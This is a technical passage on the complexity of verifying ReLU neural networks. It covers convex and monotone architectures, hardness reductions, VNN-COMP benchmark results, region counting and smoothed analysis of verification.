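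As an example, let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 2, and let

f(x) = max(0, 2 − x₁ − x₂) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − 1).

The linear program finds the minimum ⅓, at x = (⅔, 4/3). It also supplies a proof that no input does better. Since max(0, z) ≥ λz for any λ between 0 and 1,

f(x) ≥ ⅔(2 − x₁ − x₂) + ⅓(2x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − 1) = ⅓.

### Upper bounds for convex networks

A linear program overestimates the maximum of this network. Maximizing increases each h, so the program also needs an upper limit on h, and the best linear limit is the line r(z − l)/(r − l) from linear bound propagation. For the example, the three lines add up to 10/3 + (5/6)x₁ − ⅔x₂, which has a maximum of 5 at (2, 0). We can find the true maximum by checking the four corners of the input box, because a convex function takes its maximum over a box at a corner.

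| Corner | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The claim "f ≤ 4.5" is therefore true, but the linear program can't prove it.

A convex network reaches its maximum over a box at one of the box's corners. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so finding the maximum is FPT in the number of inputs d for convex networks of any depth. Froese and colleagues use the same corners to compute L∞ Lipschitz constants.

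If d is unbounded, the problem is NP-hard, and a short reduction from maximum cut shows why. Maximum cut is the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. We give each node u an input x_u between 0 and 1, and each edge between u and w the two neurons

max(0, x_u − x_w) + max(0, x_w − x_u) = |x_u − x_w|.

At a corner of the box, an edge contributes 1 if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is the size of the largest cut.

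The FPT result does not extend from boxes to all polyhedra. A reduction from multicoloured clique shows this, using the points u_a on the unit circle from the section on Lipschitz constants. For each of the k colours, take the polygon whose corners are the points for that colour's nodes. Let P be the product of these polygons. P has 2k dimensions, and each of its corners selects one node per colour.

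For an edge between node a of colour r and node b of colour l, the network contains the neuron

max(0, u_a·x_r + u_b·x_l − 2 + δ),

where x_r and x_l are the points picked for the two colours. Two different points on the circle have a dot product below 1. If δ is small enough, the neuron therefore outputs δ at corners that select both a and b, and 0 at all other corners. The maximum is δ·C(k, 2) if the graph has a multicoloured clique, and smaller if it doesn't. Upper bounds over polyhedra are thus W[1]-hard in d to violate, even for convex networks with one hidden layer.

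Verifying the upper bound becomes easy again if all inputs are allowed, because a convex function that is bounded above on the whole space must be constant. To decide whether f is ever positive, we evaluate f at the origin, and we evaluate the same network with its biases removed at the 2d points whose only nonzero entry is 1 or −1. The network f is never positive exactly when none of these 2d + 1 values is positive. Restricting the inputs to a box does not make deciding positivity easier for general networks with one hidden layer, and it makes it harder for convex networks.

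### Counting the positive output weights

With one hidden layer, the signs of the output weights determine how hard the maximum is to find. If they are all negative, the network is concave, and we can find its maximum with one linear program, just as we can find the minimum of a convex network. If k of them are positive, we can derive an algorithm that needs only 2^k linear programs, regardless of how many inputs or neurons with negative output weights there are.

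Write the network as

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ·max(0, zᵢ) − Σⱼ cⱼ·max(0, zⱼ) + b,

where the first sum covers the k neurons with positive output weights and all aᵢ and cⱼ are positive. For each subset S of these k neurons, the algorithm maximizes

Σ_{i in S} aᵢzᵢ − Σⱼ cⱼhⱼ + b

over all x in P, with hⱼ ≥ 0 and hⱼ ≥ zⱼ. No program gives a value above the network's maximum, because each aᵢzᵢ is at most aᵢ·max(0, zᵢ) and leaving a neuron out of S replaces its term by 0. The subset of neurons that are active at the best input reaches the maximum exactly.

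The tent function max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) has two positive output weights, so it takes four programs.

| Subset S | Function to maximize | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2·max(0, x − 1) | 0 |
| first | x − 2·max(0, x − 1) | 1 |
| third | x − 2 − 2·max(0, x − 1) | −1 |
| first and third | 2x − 2 − 2·max(0, x − 1) | 0 |

The largest of the four values is 1, the height of the tent.

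Finding a maximum is therefore FPT in k. For positivity without biases, testing the vertices of the inner zonotope already gave the same bound of 2^k linear programs. Stable neurons contribute affine functions, so only unstable neurons with positive output weights count towards k. Finding a minimum is FPT in the number of negative output weights.

If half of a network's 100 output weights are positive and half are negative, the algorithm solves 2^50, or about 10^15, linear programs, so it is useful only for networks that are close to concave.

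The 3-SAT network from the section on hidden neurons shows that 2^k is hard to improve. Its clause neurons all have negative output weights, and only the neurons max(0, 2xᵢ − 1), one for each variable, have positive ones, so k equals the number of variables v. Under the ETH, therefore, no algorithm finds the maximum in time 2^o(k)·poly(N). This bound would no longer be supported if the new 3-SAT algorithms are correct. But the same network works for clauses of any length, so an algorithm with running time 1.9^k·poly(N) would decide whether any such formula is satisfiable in time 1.9^v times a polynomial.

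We can extend the method to deeper networks by looking at the paths from each hidden neuron to the output. A path is positive if the product of its weights is positive, and k is the number of hidden neurons with at least one positive path. If a neuron also has negative paths, we split it into two copies, one for each kind of path. The positive copy outputs either z or 0, which gives two cases, and the negative copy is represented by a variable h with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. We again need to solve at most 2^k linear programs.

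### What the restricted networks cannot compute

Sign restrictions limit which functions a network can compute. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that monotone ReLU networks can't even approximate the maximum of two numbers. On the unit square, their average error stays above a fixed positive constant, however many neurons they have.

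This is because raising the inputs of such a network can switch neurons on but never off, so the slope in each input never decreases. By contrast, the slope of max(x₁, x₂) in x₁ falls from 1 to 0 when x₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and x₁ stays at 0.6.

Input convex networks can compute the maximum of n numbers exactly, but Bakaev and colleagues show that they need n − 1 hidden layers. Unrestricted ReLU networks need only two. Christianson and colleagues cite a theorem that input convex networks with enough depth and width can approximate any convex function as closely as desired.

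The size of monotone and input convex networks may still be a problem. In *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (2024), Hertrich and Loho prove that both kinds must be exponentially large to compute some functions. They suggest that these models "might not be the best solution for enforcing convexity", depending on whether unrestricted networks have similar lower bounds on size.

### Subtracting one monotone network from another

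One way to compute more functions is to subtract a monotone network h from another monotone network g. Over a box with lowest corner l and highest corner u, the difference f = g − h satisfies

g(l) − h(u) ≤ f(x) ≤ g(u) − h(l).

These bounds take only two evaluations of each network, but they are usually not exact. Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with the tent function, whose outputs range from 0 to 1 for inputs between 0 and 2. Writing it as x − 2·max(0, x − 1) gives bounds of −2 and 2, while writing it as min(x, 1) − max(0, x − 1) gives −1 and 1. No other choice of g and h gives a narrower range, because the width must be at least the function's total rise plus its total fall, which is 2 for the tent.

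Bakaev and colleagues cite a result that every maxout network, whose neurons take the maximum of several affine functions, is the difference of two monotone maxout networks of the same size. Exact verification therefore stays hard for such differences.

Fingerhut and colleagues therefore train networks whose bounds are nearly exact. Their training loss is the squared prediction error plus β times the width of the output bounds over a small box around each training input. The table gives the results for a function of one variable and for a simulated system of water tanks. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the predictions explain, and the width is relative to the range of outputs found by sampling.

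| β | R², one variable | Width | R², tanks | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.82 | 0.9999 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 1.02 | 0.9998 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 1.00 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.939 | 1.00 | 0.865 | 1.00 |

A small penalty makes the bounds almost exact with little or no loss of accuracy, but a large one flattens the function itself. In a separate comparison with unconstrained networks, which also included a pendulum, the sign constraints lowered the average R² by at most 0.011.

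For networks with eight layers, the bounds were 1.05 times as wide as the sampled range and took 0.21 milliseconds to compute. α-CROWN, which optimizes its linear bounds, reduced this ratio to 1.002 but took 4.3 seconds. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives the same bounds as the two evaluations on these networks but takes about eleven times as long. The bounds were much looser for networks with two layers, averaging 5.9 times the width of the sampled range. All the experiments were regression tasks, so they don't show how much the constraints would hurt an image classifier's performance.

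### A convex classifier for a power grid

Christianson and colleagues use a convex network for a task that needs only the easy direction of verification. Grid operators must know whether a planned pattern of power generation and demand would overload any line if other lines failed. The safe patterns form a polyhedron, but checking every combination of failures is slow. The network labels a pattern x as safe if f(x) ≤ 0, and it must never label an unsafe pattern as safe.

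The network's safe region, where f(x) ≤ 0, lies inside the true safe polyhedron if, for each inequality a·x ≤ β of the polyhedron, the maximum of a·x over the network's region is at most β. Since f is convex, finding each maximum is a convex problem. For a ReLU network it is a linear program, because each equation h = max(0, z) can be replaced by the conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. If the check fails, the method replaces f(x) by f(rx), with r just large enough to shrink the network's safe region into the true one. It repeats this step during training so that the network can adapt to it.

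The method was tested on a standard model of a 39-node grid, with failures of up to two lines. The safe polyhedron had 3,613 inequalities in 26 dimensions. The networks had one to three hidden layers of 50 neurons and were trained on 10,000 patterns and tested on another 2,000.

| | Convex networks | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe patterns labelled safe | 0% | 1–3% |
| Safe patterns labelled unsafe | 2–5% | 0.5–1% |

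The convex networks were 10 to 20 times faster than checking every inequality, but their guarantee comes with extra false alarms. The task suits them unusually well because the true safe region is also convex.

### Whether to restrict the architecture

The case for restricting a network's weights is strongest when the application requires the property that the restriction guarantees. Wurm notes that regulators of credit scoring and insurance pricing demand monotonicity, since a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Deciding whether an arbitrary ReLU network is monotone is coNP-complete, but a network with no negative weights is always monotone, so checking the signs of its weights is enough.

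Many tasks don't fit these restricted classes. An image classifier labels a picture correctly if the correct label's score exceeds every other score. Even if each score comes from an input convex network, the difference between two scores may not be convex. Any network with one hidden layer can be written as such a difference, because we can put its positive output weights in one convex network and its negative ones in another. Making the scores convex therefore doesn't make robustness easier to verify in the worst case.

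An alternative is to train without sign constraints and check monotonicity afterwards. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) does this by solving an optimization problem to search for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. This allows a wider range of networks, but the check is again coNP-complete.

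## Do the worst-case bounds describe networks that verifiers meet in practice?

On most benchmark networks, verifiers need far less work than the worst-case bounds allow. Trained networks may have fewer linear regions than the bounds permit, but the more important reason seems to be that verifiers never examine most regions individually, because a single bound on the network's output can cover many of them at once. Verifiers still fail to resolve many queries about image classifiers, and no single parameter is known to predict which ones.

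### Aircraft collision avoidance

A standard benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers stored the advice in a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. It outputs a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. A typical property to verify is that the score for "no turn needed" stays below some limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

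The 300 hidden neurons have 2^300, or about 2 · 10^90, conceivable activation patterns. Because there are only five inputs, the bound on the number of regions is much lower, about 1.8 · 10^38. A computer that checked a billion regions a second would still need about 6 · 10^21 years to check that many.

Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP, where the organizers run them on rented computers of equal cost with a time limit for each query. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three verifiers answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 queries and found violations in the other 47. The original verification runs for these queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

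### Which benchmarks remain unsolved

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. But about a third of the queries concern small text classifiers with one hidden layer, and the rates on some other benchmarks are much lower. The table gives the best rate on seven benchmarks. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

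| Benchmark | Year | Inputs | Weights and biases | Queries | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 2026 | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Lattice networks | 2025 | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 2025 | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 2025 | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| CORA image classifiers | 2026 | 784 or 3,072 | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84.4% |
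| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2026 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 2025 | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |

The best credible rate for CIFAR-100 in 2025 was 64.5%. Another verifier, NNV, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 queries that year, but α,β-CROWN found violations in 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must be wrong. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

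A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has roughly 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN answered every query about it. This is partly because some of those queries change only a single pixel, so their effective dimension is very low. The transformers also use non-ReLU functions, which are harder to bound.

The number of inputs is a better guide, at least when it is small. Seven of the 2025 benchmarks had networks with at most six inputs, and α,β-CROWN answered all 430 of their queries. Some of these networks generate images and have up to 68 million weights. This fits the result that verification takes polynomial time when the number of inputs and the depth are fixed, although the verifiers do not use the algorithm behind that result. The one exception in 2026 was a new version of the image-generator benchmark, on which no verifier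 solved all 21 queries.

This pattern does not hold for networks with many inputs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 150 queries about malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs, but only 129 of the 200 queries about CIFAR-100 classifiers, which have 3,072 inputs.

### Do real networks have fewer regions?

One possible explanation is that the networks people train have far fewer regions than the maximum. In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick proved that a network with m hidden neurons and random weights and biases has, on average, at most (Tm)^d/d! regions per unit of volume in the input space, if m is at least d. T depends on how steep the network's neurons are as functions of the input and on how widely the biases are spread. The depth L does not appear in the exponent. In their experiments, the number of regions stayed close to this estimate during training, even on memorization tasks meant to produce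 as many regions as possible. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser later proved, similarly, that the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows at most in proportion to width times depth.

Applying this estimate to ACAS Xu with T = 1 gives 300^5/120, or about 2 · 10^10 regions. This figure is rough because the theorem concerns random networks, but it is about 10^28 times smaller than the worst-case bound.

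The average bound barely limits the one-input networks from the section on depth, because these networks are extremely steep, which makes T enormous. To extract the leading digit of a 30-digit number, a layer must turn a tiny change in the input into an enormous change in the remainder. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce networks this steep.

Fewer regions can't be the whole explanation, however. At a thousand linear programs a second, visiting 2 · 10^10 regions would take about eight months. A query usually covers only part of the input space, and so fewer regions, but verifiers have only 116 seconds to answer it.

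For image classifiers, the estimate gives no useful limit. The CORA networks have seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, so m = 1,750, and those that classify handwritten digits have 784 inputs. For the digit networks, the formula gives about 10^612 regions, which is more than the number of conceivable activation patterns, 2^1750 or about 10^527.

### Why regions are hard to count

Checking the explanation directly would require counting regions, which Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman proved in 2025 is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. #P is the class of problems that require counting the solutions to an NP problem, and a polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-hard problem would imply P = NP.

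Counting a network's regions is hard because it can require counting the ways to direct a graph's edges without forming a cycle. We can turn any graph into a network with an input x_u for each node u and a neuron max(0, x_u − x_w) for each edge between u and w. Within a region, we can point each edge from the node with the larger input to the node with the smaller one. These directions can't form a cycle, because the inputs decrease along every edge, and each way of directing the edges without a cycle corresponds to exactly one region. A triangle's edges can be directed in 2^3 = 8 ways, two of which form cycles, so its network has six regions, one for each order of the three inputs. Linial proved in 1986 that counting the cycle-free directions is #P-hard for general graphs.

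With two hidden layers, even estimating the number of affine pieces can be computationally hard. If f is the clique network, the function max(0, f) from the earlier sections has one affine piece when there is no clique and more than one when there is. Deciding whether there is more than one piece is therefore NP-hard. If the construction is changed to add further pieces when there is a clique, an algorithm that estimates the number of pieces to within a fixed factor could distinguish the two cases.

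If the number of inputs and the depth are fixed, enumeration counts the regions in polynomial time. For networks with many inputs, researchers usually count regions along lines or planes instead. These counts can show how a network behaves near its data, but they don't give the number of regions in a 784-dimensional box.

### Does a little noise make hard networks easy?

Another explanation is that hard instances depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which small random changes would destroy. The best-known precedent is the simplex method for linear programming, which can take exponential time on specially constructed inputs but is fast in practice. In 2004 Spielman and Teng explained the difference with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses an instance and random noise then perturbs it slightly. They showed that a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time on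 average over the noise, whatever instance the adversary chooses.

In the July 2026 preprint described in the section on hidden neurons, Soltanalian argues that this explanation fails for exact verification in general. His model uses normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. It then rounds each weight and bias to a fixed number of binary digits and limits it to the range from −2 to 2, so that the verifier receives ordinary finite numbers. The input box and the threshold don't change.

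The theorem rules out an exact verifier whose expected running time is polynomial in the network's size, the number of digits and 1/σ for every network the adversary can choose. It assumes, as most researchers believe, that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. The theorem already holds for σ = 2^−11 (about 0.0005) and for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons each have at most three inputs.

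The proof relies on a gap of c/30, where c is the number of clauses, between the network's maximum for satisfiable formulas and its maximum for formulas far from satisfiable. The threshold lies in the middle of this gap, so the noise must move the output by at least c/60 to change the answer. Soltanalian bounds the effect of each weight and bias; for example, changing a hidden neuron's weight by δ changes the output by at most 2δ anywhere in the box. These factors add up to at most 23c over the whole network. Since the average size of the noise in one weight is about 0.8σ, the expected total shift is at most about 0.009c, which is less than the c/60 (about 0.017c) needed to change the answer.

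The total shift also becomes more predictable as the number of clauses c grows, and the probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−c/8). The proof uses formulas with at least 64 clauses, so this probability is below 0.04%. A fast verifier would give a fast randomized algorithm for these formulas. The algorithm would build the network, add noise and run the verifier, stopping it if it takes 100 times its expected running time.

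Soltanalian also simulated what happens when the margin does not grow. He joined up to 128 copies of a small network, with a contradiction either in every copy or in only one. He recorded the noise level at which his bound still guarantees the right answer in half of all trials. With a contradiction in every copy, this level barely changed, from 0.00115 for one copy to 0.00113 for 128. With a single contradiction, it fell to 0.0000085.

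The difference matters for the parameterized results because many of their networks have margins that don't grow. In the clique network, a missing edge lowers the maximum by 1 regardless of how many neurons there are. The deep one-input networks only work if their thresholds are correct to dozens of digits. Soltanalian's theorem doesn't cover either case, since its networks need about as many inputs as the formula has variables. He says that polynomial-time algorithms might still exist for noisy networks with a fixed number of inputs or few unstable neurons. It is therefore an open question whether W[1]-hardness in d still holds for noisy networks.

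The theorem also does not establish how hard typical trained networks are to verify, because an adversary chooses the network before the noise is added. Training might produce wide margins or other regularities that make verification easier. The preprint is a technical report by a single author, who acknowledges relying substantially on language models to explore the proof and draft the text.

### How one bound covers many regions

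The competition gives more direct evidence that verifiers can ignore most regions. SuperSimple, a 2026 entry, never splits a problem into cases. It first runs an attack that follows the network's gradient to search for a violation, then uses linear bound propagation to try to prove the claim for the whole input set at once. If neither works, it stops without an answer.

The table compares SuperSimple with the best result of any verifier that branches.

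| Benchmark, 2026 | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: best | Violations: SuperSimple | Violations: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| CORA image classifiers | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| Control systems (cersyve) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

On ACAS Xu, computing bounds once proves 39% of the true claims, each of which covers a set of inputs that may contain millions of regions. On CIFAR-100 it proves none, but that benchmark excludes queries that a basic version of the same method could prove.

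Violations are much easier to find than proofs. On these four benchmarks, the attack finds 203 of the 213 known violations without branching, while the bounds alone prove only 75 of the 297 claims. Exhaustive search is therefore needed mainly for claims that are true or whose violations are so rare that attacks miss them.

When the bounds don't prove the whole claim, they may still prove it for most of the inputs. Suppose a network has five inputs between 0 and 1, the claim is f(x) ≥ 0, and bound propagation yields

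f(x) ≥ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − ½.

The claim then holds for every input whose entries sum to at least ½. Any remaining input has a smaller sum, so each of its entries is below ½. The verifier can therefore halve the width of the original box in every dimension, which leaves 1/32 of the volume. Bounds on the smaller box are usually tighter, so the next round may finish the proof.

Zhou and colleagues apply their clipping methods to these output bounds as well as to the inequalities from splits. Shrinking the box with one inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs, and obtaining the inequality requires no extra computation because bound propagation has already produced it. They report up to 96% fewer subproblems on some benchmarks. For the collision-avoidance networks, their verifier with complete clipping examined 1.5 million subproblems in total, while a single network has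 an estimated 2 · 10^10 regions.

This method is not guaranteed to succeed. A bound can settle a large part of the input set only if the network's output there is far from the threshold. When the clique network is built from a graph without a clique, its output at a great many points is still within 1 of the value it would reach if the graph had one, and a verifier has to rule out each of those points.

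### What a benchmark can show

A lower bound such as n^Ω(d) means that every algorithm is slow on some networks in a class, and that its worst-case running time grows at least at a given rate as the networks grow. It doesn't imply that most networks in the class are slow to verify, or that any network of a particular size is. A benchmark measures how certain programs perform on certain queries within a time limit, so solving all of ACAS Xu or failing on CIFAR-100 neither contradicts nor confirms the lower bounds.

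One benchmark tests verifiers on the kind of network that hardness proofs use. Its author, Edoardo Manino, turned 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks with one hidden layer of up to 700 neurons. In 2025 three verifiers solved all 100 queries. A fourth, PyRAT, found a satisfying input for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsatisfiable. Random formulas of this size are also easy for modern SAT solvers, and the lower bounds concern much larger ones.

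The choice of queries can also make networks look harder to verify than they usually are. A 2026 benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to be robust and easy to verify. Its creator ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about these networks, and α,β-CROWN answered 95% of them within 1,000 seconds. He then selected 60 of the queries, including 18 that had timed out and 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. The best verifier in the competition solved 63.3% of these 60.

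### Does any parameter predict the solving time?

The 60,000 queries, 10,000 for each network, allow a rare comparison between networks of the same shape. The table gives the share of each network's queries that timed out after 1,000 seconds. ε is the largest change allowed in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images and ε | Standard width | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
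| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

The two standard CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture, so the number of inputs, depth, width and number of hidden neurons can't explain why the network for ε = 2/255 timed out five times as often, even though its input boxes were smaller. Training probably explains the difference, since each network was trained for its own ε, and training against larger changes may leave fewer neurons unstable. The competition report doesn't give the number of unstable neurons, so we can't check this. The wide networks timed out more often in two cases but not in the third.

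There is some evidence that unstable neurons matter in their own right. A program called ReluSplitter, by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation z always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is stable and outputs z. We can replace it with two unstable neurons, because

z = 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z).

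In 2025 the competition included 220 queries based on older benchmarks, many of them rewritten in this way. The best verifier solved 77.7% and the second best 35%, although the rewritten queries had three times the usual time limit. The published rates combine original and rewritten queries, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the extra unstable neurons. But the rewriting doesn't change the function or the claim, so any slowdown it causes must come from how the network represents the function.

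A reliable prediction would need a study that compares solving times across many benchmarks with the number of unstable neurons, or with the number of neurons that quick bounds leave undecided. No such study seems to exist for any single parameter. In 2025, Kaulen, König and Hoos presented a related method that predicts, while branch and bound is running, whether it will finish in the remaining time. The method combines several features of the query and of the search so far.
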